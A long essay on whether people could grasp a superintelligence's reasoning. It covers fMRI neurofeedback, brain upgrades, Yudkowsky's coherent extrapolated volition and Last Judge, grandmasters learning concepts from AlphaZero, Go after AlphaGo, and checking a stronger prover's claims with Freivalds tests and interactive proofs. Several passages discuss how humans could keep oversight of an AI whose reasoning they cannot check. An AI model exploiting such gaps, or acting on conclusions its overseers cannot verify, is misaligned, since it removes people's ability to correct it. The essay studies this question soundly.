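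Researchers can sometimes write information into a brain without wires. In *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation* (2011), Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues first scanned ten adults while they looked at blurred stripes tilted at one of three angles, and trained a program to identify the angle from activity in the early visual cortex. The subjects then did five or ten days of training without seeing the stripes. The researchers asked them to "somehow" control activity in the back of the brain to make a green disc grow, and paid them more for bigger discs. The disc grew when their brain activity resembled the pattern for the angle the researchers had picked at random for each person.

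Afterwards the subjects were better at recognising that angle through heavy visual noise, but no better at recognising the other two. Subjects who had produced more of the pattern improved more. Six other people, who took only the tests, did not improve. None of the trained subjects guessed what the disc meant. Even after the researchers told them that it stood for one of the three angles, they did no better than chance at choosing which.

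A critic named Huang questioned whether people could learn a specific brain pattern this way. *Response to Comment on 'Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation'* (2016) replied that the subjects' brain activity had become more and more like the activity real stripes produce. *Resting-state functional connectivity-based biomarkers and functional MRI-based neurofeedback for psychiatric disorders* (2017) describes how other teams have since applied the method to people's fears and their confidence in their own judgements. If the result holds, it is a worrying precedent for the engineers, because the subjects gained a skill that they could not describe and did not know they had.

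More recent progress with brain implants has mostly been in reading from brains. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford reported that implants could decode sentences people with paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy. Writing to brains has progressed more slowly. A recent review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, calls memory implants "still largely exploratory" because scientists do not fully understand how human memory works. Another, *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks for next-generation hippocampal memory prosthetics*, argues that the next generation will need electrodes, computing and control hardware designed together. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients With a History of Head Impact* cites earlier work in which cruder stimulation, using high, fixed-frequency pulses to the hippocampus,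 made memory worse.

These experiments are far from installing a concept, because every one of the patterns came from a brain that already had the memory or had already seen the stripes. If no human has a concept, researchers have no brain to record it from. The superintelligence would have to work out what activity a given engineer's brain would show if she had the concept, and then produce that activity. Perhaps it could, since its neuroscience might be centuries ahead of ours, and experiments from 2011 or 2024 are weak evidence of what it could eventually do.

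### Why understanding may not fit in a module

Better tools may not be enough, because understanding may be the wrong kind of thing to install. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor argued that human thought has built-in limits, and that only some of the mind consists of modules, which do their jobs with very little information from elsewhere. For example, two equal lines, one with arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards, look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, because the measurement doesn't reach the part of the mind that judges length by eye.

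Fodor thought that working out what to believe is different, because anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant. A remark about tides might settle an argument about a bridge. How much a piece of evidence counts also depends on everything else the person believes. If Fodor was right, an engineer who received a missing concept as a module would be like someone looking at the two lines. The module would produce judgments about the device, and nothing else she knew could correct them.

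For her to understand the argument, the designers would have to connect the new concepts to the ones she already has. If the argument needs 100 new concepts, and each might relate to any of 1,000 existing ones, there are 100,000 possible connections, plus 4,950 among the new concepts themselves. A colleague with a different education would need a different set of connections.

Some of the connections would also involve her values. An argument that a device is too dangerous depends on what the device endangers and why losing that would be serious. She would grasp this partly through what she has loved or been afraid of losing. If the designers wrote the reaction into her brain along with the concept, they would be deciding what she cares about.

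There is some evidence, however, that knowledge is not spread evenly through the brain. In 1984 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described patients who had recovered from a brain infection and could say a lot about tools but very little about animals. But damage is a poor guide to what designers could add, because a stroke can take away a woman's French while no equally simple event could give it to her.

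A more promising upgrade might add mental capacity and leave the person to learn the content by studying. With an implant that let her keep 500 of the 10,000 steps in mind instead of a handful, an engineer could learn the missing concepts from books and teachers, make the connections herself and draw her own conclusions. Even this would take time. Brent Roeder says in Physics World's *Neural prosthetic aims to boost memory* that most brain interfaces leave the brain to work out how to use what it receives, and an engineer's brain would presumably have to learn to use a larger memory. The upgrade would also fail if cognitive closure is real and the concepts are out of reach for a human mind of any size.

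### Judging an upgrade before having it

Psy-Kosh's remark that people might need an upgrade before they could judge one leads to a regress. To tell whether an upgrade is safe, an engineer has to know what it will do to her judgement. If she can't work that out with her present mind, she needs an earlier upgrade, which she also has to judge. This continues until she finds a change small enough to assess with her present mind, accepts one on trust, or gives up.

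Waiting to see how she feels afterwards does not solve the problem, since a bad edit can remove her ability to notice it. Suppose an upgrade is equally likely to be sound or to have removed that ability. After a sound upgrade, 99 engineers in 100 say they are glad they had it. After a bad one, 90 in 100 also say so, because it has changed what they would object to. One engineer's approval then raises the chance that the upgrade was sound from 50 percent to about 52, while one engineer's objection raises the chance that it was bad from 50 percent to about 91. So upgraded people's complaints deserve much more attention than their enthusiasm.

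One reply is to change the brain in small steps and undo any that go wrong. A commenter under "Devil's Offers" compared this to how Windows XP handled a new screen resolution, which it reversed after a few seconds in case the user could no longer see the screen. That works because a blank screen doesn't affect the user's ability to notice the problem. Another commenter proposed changing one thing at a time with an automatic time limit, but saw that this fails when the change is to what the person wants.

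Small steps also add up. If each of 100 steps altered a random 1 percent of an engineer's values, she would keep only about 37 percent of them, even if no single step alarmed her. She could guard against this by answering a few hundred hard questions at the start and comparing her later answers with those, instead of with her answers from the previous step. She would still have to decide which differences were improvements.

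It is also not obvious that the steps in changing a brain can be reversed. *Decoded fMRI neurofeedback can induce bidirectional behavioral changes within single participants* (2016) describes people who learned, by a method like Shibata's, to be more confident in their judgements and then less confident, or the other way round. The result depended strongly on which came first, and earlier training interfered with later training, so training in the opposite direction does not simply undo the first change. The effects of such training can last for months.

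Even a perfect reversal would have a drawback, because the person would lose the understanding she had gained. In Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), an operation makes a man with a low IQ brilliant, and he uses his new intelligence to work out that the effect will not last, then loses that intelligence. An engineer whose upgrade was reversed might be unable to follow her own notes. She could report that she had once understood the argument and agreed with it. Her report would be some evidence for the argument, but she would be relying on her former self's judgment.

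The engineer might instead send someone else first, ideally a copy of herself. One commenter suggested making many copies and letting a majority, or two-thirds, decide whether to rescue one that had harmed itself. James Miller replied that in the world of Wright's novel the copies would become free individuals who could alter their own minds, and that their maker would have to support them until they came of age, which means the engineer could not use her copy as a test subject.

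The upgraded copy also could not simply tell the original engineer what she had learned, because there would now be a capability gap between them. But the original engineer would be an unaltered observer, which is an advantage over testing the upgrade on herself. She could see whether the copy kept her promises, still loved the same people and made better predictions about small devices. Ten copies with the same upgrade would add little evidence, since they would share any flaw in it. Agreement between copies would be far more informative if their upgrades came from designers who had worked independently.

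I think the best reply to the regress is that ordinary education has the same structure. A six-year-old can't judge whether she should learn algebra, and a student entering medical school can't know how ten years of seeing illness and death will change what she cares about. If the regress were a decisive objection, no child could reasonably go to school or grow up, and most people don't believe that.

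Education differs from a brain upgrade in several ways. A medical student considers each idea with the mind she already has, and can argue with it, misremember it or drop out. Her teachers disagree with one another, and they can't directly control what she finds convincing. Millions of people have been through medical school before her, and people who never went can see how they turned out. Education that lacks these features is usually called indoctrination. An upgrade could have some of them if it were slow, added capacity but left the conclusions to her, and had rival designers and many people who had declined it. A superintelligence acting alone could arrange most of this, but it could hardly supply rival designers who were independent of it.

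### Who would do the understanding

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks some choices would stay hard even with better evidence. In *Transformative Experience* (2014) she imagines a person with a single chance to become a vampire. All the person's friends who have become vampires say that their new life is wonderful and that no human could understand why. Paul calls this change epistemically transformative, because the person can't know what being a vampire is like without becoming one, and personally transformative, because it would change what the person most wants.

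The usual way to make a rational choice is to estimate how likely each outcome is and how good it would be, multiply the two, and add up the results. Paul argues that the woman can't estimate how good a vampire's life would be for her. Even if she could, it is unclear whether her present or future preferences should set the value. Relying on her friends' reports would mean basing an intimate decision on other people's testimony. Paul suggests that she instead ask herself whether she wants to find out who she would become.

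Her critics answer that people often sensibly rely on testimony about experiences they haven't had. That answer is less reassuring here, since a bad upgrade would also make the friends enthusiastic. But the engineers want the upgrade in order to find out whether a device would harm people, not for what it would feel like, and an engineer might accept a life she can't picture for that purpose, as a soldier does. The change in preferences should trouble her more, because if she no longer minds the harm after the upgrade, she will follow all 10,000 steps and build the device anyway.

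Nicholas Agar, a philosopher in New Zealand, opposes radical enhancement, which he defines as raising important human abilities far beyond what is now possible. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he argues that much of what makes a life good is good for humans in particular, so someone who ceased to be human in the relevant sense could lose it even if they gained a great deal in other ways. An engineer who could follow a 10,000-step explanation as easily as a joke might find her oldest friends unbearably slow. Agar also thinks changes this large can break the connections that make a later person the same one who chose them. He defends moderate enhancement in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014).

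Agar's position raises a fair question about where moderate enhancement ends. Children lose their delight in dolls and few adults mourn it, so the loss of old pleasures alone can't be the objection to radical enhancement. Agar can reply that a child grows into the kind of life the adults around her already lead, whereas nobody already lives the kind of life that radical enhancement would bring.

In "Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy" (2002), Mark Walker considers the possibility that philosophers have failed to answer their largest questions because human minds are not capable enough. He would rather make better philosophers than have the existing ones ask smaller questions. If the answers are worth having, he sees no reason to give up on them just because the present species can't reach them.

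Walker and Agar disagree about why understanding matters. Walker is right if it matters only that somebody grasps the truth, but then it is hard to see why any human needs to change, since the superintelligence already grasps it. If the people who asked need to understand the answer themselves, an upgrade helps only if they remain the same people afterwards, so Agar's doubts have to be answered. The engineers' case falls between these. They need someone who understands the argument and whom they can trust to share their values. She needn't be one of the engineers, but she would have to be similar enough to them that they could tell what she thinks and cares about.

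### Predicting the upgraded instead of creating them

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a way to get the benefit of wiser people's decisions without changing anybody. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in a clear sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to everyone. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would act where these predicted wishes agree.

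When asked how this would work, Yudkowsky described hypothetical upgrades to a person's mind. The AI would estimate what a person would believe if someone added new knowledge to her mind, had her think for a year, and gave her fifty years to grow up. In the case of the device, the AI would leave the real engineers unchanged and predict what they would decide if they had these upgrades and could follow the argument.

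He measures how far such a prediction goes by its "distance." At a short distance, people would readily agree with the conclusion if someone explained it to them. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before they found it obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. A ban based on concepts no human has is at a long distance, at least as far as its reasons go.

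According to the essay, distance should weaken instructions to do something much faster than it weakens warnings. Yudkowsky's example is cheesecake. If people's very distant future selves would probably value it enormously, for reasons nobody alive could grasp, that is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake but a decent reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecake. Under this rule, a "no" to the device from distant future selves could carry weight where a "build it" would not. Two days later, Yudkowsky was less sure of the rule and reclassified it as one that people might want to live under, but not necessarily one to build in from the start.

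A similar regress arises here, because somebody has to choose which imaginary upgrades the AI applies. Yudkowsky says the AI can't begin by asking what people would count as wisdom if they were wiser, but it can ask what they would count as wisdom if they knew more and thought faster. It can then put the same question to those predicted people, and keep track of how far they move from the real ones. This process works like the small steps above and carries the same risk of drift, but a mistaken prediction harms nobody until the AI acts on it.

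There may also be no clear boundary between predicting a person and creating one. If an accurate prediction had to be so detailed that the predicted engineer was conscious, the AI would have created upgraded people after all, and would have to decide what to do with them. Yudkowsky hoped that predictions about humanity as a whole could be less detailed. For example, the AI might be 99 percent sure that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree on something without modelling any individual closely. He admitted that a rule against conscious simulations might bias the results, and he had no solution to this problem.

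Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before the AI went ahead, though he was not certain that the theory would require one. The judge could veto the outcome but not change it, because any more influence would let one person shape everyone else's future. Yudkowsky thought the programmers might reasonably try another design if the judge said no, but no more than about three times in all.

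Because the Last Judge has not had the upgrade, the judge's approval means more than approval that came with the upgrade. But the job is very hard. Yudkowsky points out that an American from 1800 would be horrified by much in the America of 2000, including things that people in 2000 rightly counted as progress. Even the best future would horrify the judge in some way, so a judge who vetoed everything shocking would veto every good future, but one who had learned to overlook shock might allow a catastrophe. The judge sees what would happen but not the full reasoning behind it, which would be too long and strange to follow.

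Yudkowsky did not want the rest of humanity to see the reasoning either. He guessed that if a CEV argued with people, or even showed how it reached its conclusions, it "would hurt us", because people would ask the machine instead of working out their own philosophies. But he wanted any rules it set to be few and simple enough for people to learn. Engineers might therefore know what they could not build as clearly as they know that they can't build a perpetual motion machine, but not know the reason for the rule. He meant this to be temporary. People would keep their own opinions, go on growing up, and eventually decide such things by voting directly.

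Until then, the reasons would be those of predicted people who do not exist. Even those people might not share them, since Yudkowsky expected the AI to settle for something acceptable across a whole spread of predicted people, which might not be the best decision according to any of them. The engineers could keep asking about redesigns and getting correct answers. But if the prediction had gone wrong somewhere, and the AI had forbidden a harmless machine that would have saved a million lives, nobody alive could find the mistake by checking the argument.

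## Chess and Go players who learned from superhuman programs

Top chess and Go players have spent years studying with programs that none of them can beat. They are better placed than the engineers because they can test what they have learned in their next game. The capability gap is also easy to measure, since both games use Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. Beheim (2025) notes in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that no human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, while DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. With that gap, the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600.

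DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go, by playing against itself without any human games to copy. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that no human had, then tried to teach them to some of the best players alive. They first released the work in 2023 as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

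### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising, with a search that tries many continuations. Each layer of the network represents the position as a list of numbers, called activations. In layer 19, one of the two layers the researchers chose, the list has 16,384 numbers.

These lists contain some familiar concepts. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game. The overlap may be smaller in layers nearer the final decision. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with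 up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones.

Schut and colleagues wanted to find chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and humans lack. To check whether there was any, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent patterns in the activations. In layer 19, the human games produced 7,857 and AlphaZero's games 8,269, about 5 percent more. The positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied, so variety does not explain the difference. This evidence is indirect, however, because a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in recorded games.

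The researchers treat a concept as a direction among the activations, which in practice is a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find the weights, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with a line it had considered and rejected, and solved this problem:

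minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …, subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here v is the list of weights, zₜ⁺ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ is the same for the rejected line. (As written, a list of zeros would qualify, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher by some margin.)

Suppose each position had only three activations. After one move they are (2, 1, 5) in the chosen line and (2, 4, 3) in the rejected one, and after two moves they are (3, 2, 6) and (3, 1, 2). The first number is always the same in both lines. The second is lower in the chosen line after one move but higher after two. Only the third is higher in the chosen line both times, so the weights (0, 0, 1) select it. With 16,384 activations, keeping the total of the weights small forces most of them to zero, which makes the result more likely to be one idea than a mixture. Reversing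 the inequality finds plans whose purpose is to prevent something. The researchers also used several rejected lines, branching off at different moves, to narrow down the answer.

The researchers looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The weaker version's expected score against the stronger was about 39 percent, so AlphaZero had learned the differences between them late in its training.

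Most of the directions they found were useless for teaching, because some stood for ideas that players already know and others applied to a single position. The researchers therefore first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this pupil by distillation on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Another copy, trained for comparison on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. With a good concept, 50 passes through a small set of positions brought the pupil to a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of training by self-play. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

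The second filter tested novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining concept from the main patterns in human games and then from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1 percent, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The pupil in the first filter was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same design as its teacher. An idea that one network easily learns from a similar one may not suit a human brain, and the filter may have discarded ideas that a grandmaster could have learned. The grandmasters also studied only the small part of AlphaZero's knowledge that had already proved easy to teach to a network, so their results can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

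### A bishop that takes the long way round

In one of the puzzles, White must choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moves a bishop to e3, which brings it into play and helps to control the centre, as chess books recommend. AlphaZero moves the bishop further, to g5. Black drives it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. Each side has spent one extra move, and the position differs from the grandmaster's only in that Black's pawn is one square further forward.

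Black's king then castles behind that pawn. Two moves later White's queen captures in the middle of the board, and Black's knight jumps aside to uncover a bishop's attack on the queen. White takes the knight with a pawn, gives up the queen, and then takes the bishop. Players usually count a queen as 9 points and a knight and bishop as 6 together, so White seems to have lost 3 points. White doesn't win them back at once, but keeps bringing out pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White is still better because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its starting square.

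A club player can follow this explanation and learn why the bishop took a detour. She still doesn't know why an exposed king is worth three points in this position when it often isn't. That judgement rests on the many continuations AlphaZero examined and on a network trained on a huge number of games. Like engineers who have read thirty steps of a 10,000-step argument, she has seen only a small part of the reasoning. If she gave up her own queen the next time an opponent's pawn stood on h6, she would probably lose.

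Another puzzle illustrates the same concept. White makes a quiet queen move to d2, and five moves later offers a pawn that has been sheltering White's own king. A grandmaster gave several good reasons for the queen move but called the idea behind the pawn offer "not natural". In both puzzles, a modest move prepares an unusual sacrifice whose benefits emerge slowly. Schut and colleagues concede that this description may miss much of the concept, and that it isn't obvious exactly what the two positions share. They also mapped the concept's connections to familiar ones and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which hint at what the concept is but don't define it.

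So this may be a real example of an idea that people have no word for. Yet the grandmaster who studied it at least partly grasped it, solving none of four puzzles on the concept beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards.

### What the grandmasters learned

All four players in the study were past or present world champions, ranked in the top 0.004 percent of players internationally. Each worked on three or four concepts that none of the others studied. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they tried four new puzzles per concept. Nobody explained the concepts in words or told the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

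| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published table lists a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, but going from 6 of 16 (37.5 percent) to 7 of 15 (46.7 percent) is a gain of about 9 points. Together, the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

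These are small numbers. If study made no difference and each of the ten changes was equally likely to go either way, at least eight would be improvements about 5 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That error looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, any results that fit their counts give an error of at least 0.32. The gain may well be real, but it is less certain than they report, and they present the study only as a proof of concept.

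A larger problem is that no other grandmasters took both sets of puzzles without studying the concepts. The new puzzles may have been slightly easier, although the researchers divided them at random. The player who began with no correct answers could not have done worse the second time. All four had also just seen a series of solutions in which the best move was quiet or strange, so they may simply have started to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level, because they already look for surprising moves routinely.

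In the experiment on networks, some of the student networks studied random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. A second group of grandmasters could have done the same before taking the same puzzles, which would have settled much of this. If they had improved as much as the first group, the gain would have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style and not from learning any particular concept. This would be a stricter version of the comparison that Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires.

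The players explained the point of many moves and found some of the ideas clever, which suggests that they understood something. But following a solution is much easier than finding one. Even after seeing AlphaZero's answer, one player described an idea as hard to spot, and after study the players still missed more than half of the new puzzles.

The grandmasters might have learned more if they could have played their own moves and seen how AlphaZero replied. Schut and colleagues gave them limited time and a fixed set of continuations, but suggest allowing this for future pupils. With that option, the grandmaster who preferred e3 could have tried the queen sacrifice with Black's pawn still on its starting square and seen it fail. Professional Go players have been able to test moves this way since 2017.

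### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

The Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. On move 37 of the second game, it played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn as children to make this move only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the recollection of David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. After losing 3–0 to a later version in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

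Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning and compared it with the chance after the move the program would have made. This required 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 per move. Shin and colleagues found that professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded in that situation before, and these new moves were associated with better play.

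The timing of the improvement in professional Go after 2016 suggests that the programs caused it, though it could have had other causes. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues that found the quality of professional moves stayed fairly steady until early 2017, when a free program of AlphaGo's type came out. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two percentage points within two years. Younger players gained much more than older ones. AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol had been available since the previous spring, so seeing a stronger player's moves seems to have helped players much less than being able to ask a program about their own.

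A natural experiment supports the same conclusion. Korean professionals doing military service, who could not use the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their colleagues outside the army did. Military service may also have left them less time to practise, so the programs may not account for the whole difference.

It is harder to tell whether the players understand more or have memorised more. A program rates their moves, so a player who memorises the moves it rates highest will score well without understanding them. Since 2017, human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often, as they would if players were memorising. Silver says that professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners, and use them in top competitions. Choi and colleagues also found the largest gains early in the game, where preparation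 at home is most useful. Even the new moves that Shin and colleagues counted don't settle the question, because a player may have invented them or learned them from a program.

Beheim's results count against the simplest account, that professionals merely replaced their old openings with the programs' choices. He analysed 118,348 games played between humans from 1600 to 2024. If the simplest account were right, the mix of openings should have changed and stayed changed. The yearly rate of change did jump in 2018, but it soon fell back to its level before AlphaGo, and no new families of openings appeared. Openings had changed far more radically in the 1930s. But much of his evidence comes from the first few moves, and the new corner sequences mostly come later, so the programs could have changed a great deal that his measure would miss. He suggests that people and programs have partly converged.

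Players also deferred to authority long before strong programs existed. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the century, criticised the eighth move of a popular opening. The move had a respectable record, but professionals soon stopped playing it. Some of them may have seen what was wrong with it and others may have only trusted his judgment, but their game records would look the same.

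Researchers could distinguish memorisation from understanding by looking at what happens when an opponent leaves the standard sequence with a slightly inferior move. A player who understands the sequence should be able to punish that move, whereas memorising it only prepares a player for the usual replies. Existing studies report averages over all kinds of positions, and either explanation could produce a two-point rise in the average.

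### Strategies that survive without the machine

Go professionals still have access to the programs, but Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether people would keep a machine's strategy after the machine was gone. They paid 1,155 participants to find ten-move paths through small networks. Each move changed the participant's score, by anything from a loss of 50 points to a gain of 400. The 400-point moves could be reached only after early losses. People dislike losses and tend to look only a step or two ahead, so the researchers expected them to take the small early gains, even though taking those gains made a score above 2,000 impossible.

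The participants formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations were entirely human. In the other half, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that learned by trial and error. In five minutes of practice, a machine could train on 1,000 networks and a person on six. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched and copied that player's moves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. Every network was new, so nobody could succeed by memorising a path.

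Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy of accepting early losses, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90 percent of the second generation chose a machine to learn from. All 15 of these populations learned the strategy, and nine still had it in the last generation, whose players had never watched a machine.

The mixed populations outscored the all-human ones by about 405 points in the generation that could watch the machines directly. Three generations later they still led by 229 points, though this estimate is less certain (95 percent interval, 72 to 407 points).

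In each of the later mixed generations, between about 30 and 50 percent of players wrote that they had accepted losses on purpose. The next generation did not see these notes, so each of these players had worked out the point of the strategy by watching and trying. In the all-human populations, almost nobody mentioned it. Stating the strategy and using it on a new network covers a good part of Hills's list. This result is much more encouraging than that of the wheel experiment, in which the wheels got faster but understanding did not improve.

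Two differences between the tasks may explain this. The network strategy fits in one sentence, whereas the best wheel is a compromise between two conflicting principles. Learners in the network task could also choose whom to copy, while each student with a wheel had only one predecessor. In a computer simulation of their experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues found that the machines' advantage disappeared by the last generation if learners copied someone at random instead of the best performer. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, an algorithm helped the people who came directly after it in a chain, but people further along soon lost the gain, apparently because the solution went against their own inclinations.

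Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery will last among humans if it is hard for people to find, easy enough to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do. They contrast Go with AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists use its predictions constantly but have not yet gained new intuitions from it about how proteins fold.

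The engineers would have particular trouble with the last condition, visible success. The players in the experiment could see who had scored best, and in chess and Go the better idea tends to win. But a dangerous device may look like a success for a long time. Suppose it makes a large profit nine times in ten and otherwise causes a catastrophe. Among five teams of engineers, the ones who built it would usually have the best results. People who copied whoever was doing best would learn to build it, and the superintelligence's warning would stop being passed on, even if everyone had understood it easily.

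### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves, and the pupils in the network task saw demonstrations by machines, but neither group was given reasons in words. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues (2018) tried providing written explanations in "Ultra-Strong Machine Learning", the first direct attempt to meet Michie's strictest criterion with human pupils. Their program learns from examples and writes its conclusions as short logical rules. The concepts were relational, like "grandparent", which depends on how people are connected rather than how they look. Participants could not work out the concept from examples alone, but those who read the program's rule could apply it correctly.

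This result is encouraging for the engineers because it shows that an idea can be hard to discover but easy to understand once someone states it. Boyd's "easy" cases are similar. But the study also found a difficulty with concepts that a program invents. A program sometimes invents an intermediate concept to keep its rules short, as a person might define "parent" and then use it to define "grandparent". People found the rules harder to understand when the invented concept had a meaningless label instead of a name. A superintelligence that had to introduce a hundred new concepts would face this difficulty with each one.

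In "Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning", Lun Ai and colleagues (2021) showed that a correct explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation. Their participants learned a disguised version of noughts and crosses, and some also received rules for winning that a program had learned. Some rules made people play significantly better than those who had learned alone, while others made them play significantly worse.

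Ai and colleagues explain the difference with what they call a cognitive window. The rule must be simple enough for the person to learn, and using it must take less mental effort than solving the problem in the person's own way. In noughts and crosses, "take a square that threatens two lines at once" probably meets both conditions, because a player can check it at a glance. A rule for the move before that might be "take a square that will let you make such a double threat whatever your opponent does". This rule is equally correct, but the player has to imagine every reply and look for a double threat after each one. She may lose track halfway and choose a worse move than she would have found by herself.

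A rule can be short enough to read and still be too much work to use. If someone wrote out AlphaZero's full reasons for its queen sacrifice, even a world champion would almost certainly find them too much work to apply. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by showing examples to grandmasters, who had long experience of drawing lessons from positions. The engineers have no comparable experience with forbidden devices. They might work through a correct thirty-step explanation for their low-power redesign and still get the wrong answer, whereas without the explanation they would have known they had to ask.

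## Accepting a proof that nobody understands

A certificate is less demanding for the engineers than an explanation, because they only have to run a check. When the claim is mathematical, such checks can work across any capability gap. Mathematicians have been learning what it is like to rely on them since the autumn of 2026.

### Checking a product without working it out

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, gives a third of the same size. The standard method takes 1,000 multiplications for each of the product's million entries, or a billion in all. Suppose a machine returns a matrix C as the product. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test such an answer with much less computation.

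The checker tosses a coin 1,000 times and writes the results as a column r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. Each of these three products takes a million multiplications, so the test takes three million. If C is right, the two results always agree.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the machine gives C the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the checker misses the error. If r is (0, 1), she gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C.

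A wrong matrix fails the check at least half the time, whatever the error. Suppose the checker has made every toss except the one for a wrong entry's column. Changing this last toss from 0 to 1 adds the correct entry to one result and the wrong entry to the other, so the two results can't agree for both values of the toss.

Twenty tests with fresh coin tosses take 60 million multiplications, and a wrong matrix has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all. The machine's intelligence doesn't change that chance unless the machine can predict the tosses, in which case it could choose an error that all twenty tests would miss. The checker ends up almost certain that C is right, but she understands no better than before why any entry has its value.

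### Questioning a prover

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described interactive proofs, in which the checker may also ask the prover questions. The prover has unlimited computing power. The checker can flip coins, but her computing time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. An honest prover must convince her with a probability of at least two thirds if the claim is true, and no prover may convince her with a probability above one third if it is false. She can make both kinds of error as rare as she likes by repeating the conversation and accepting the majority result.

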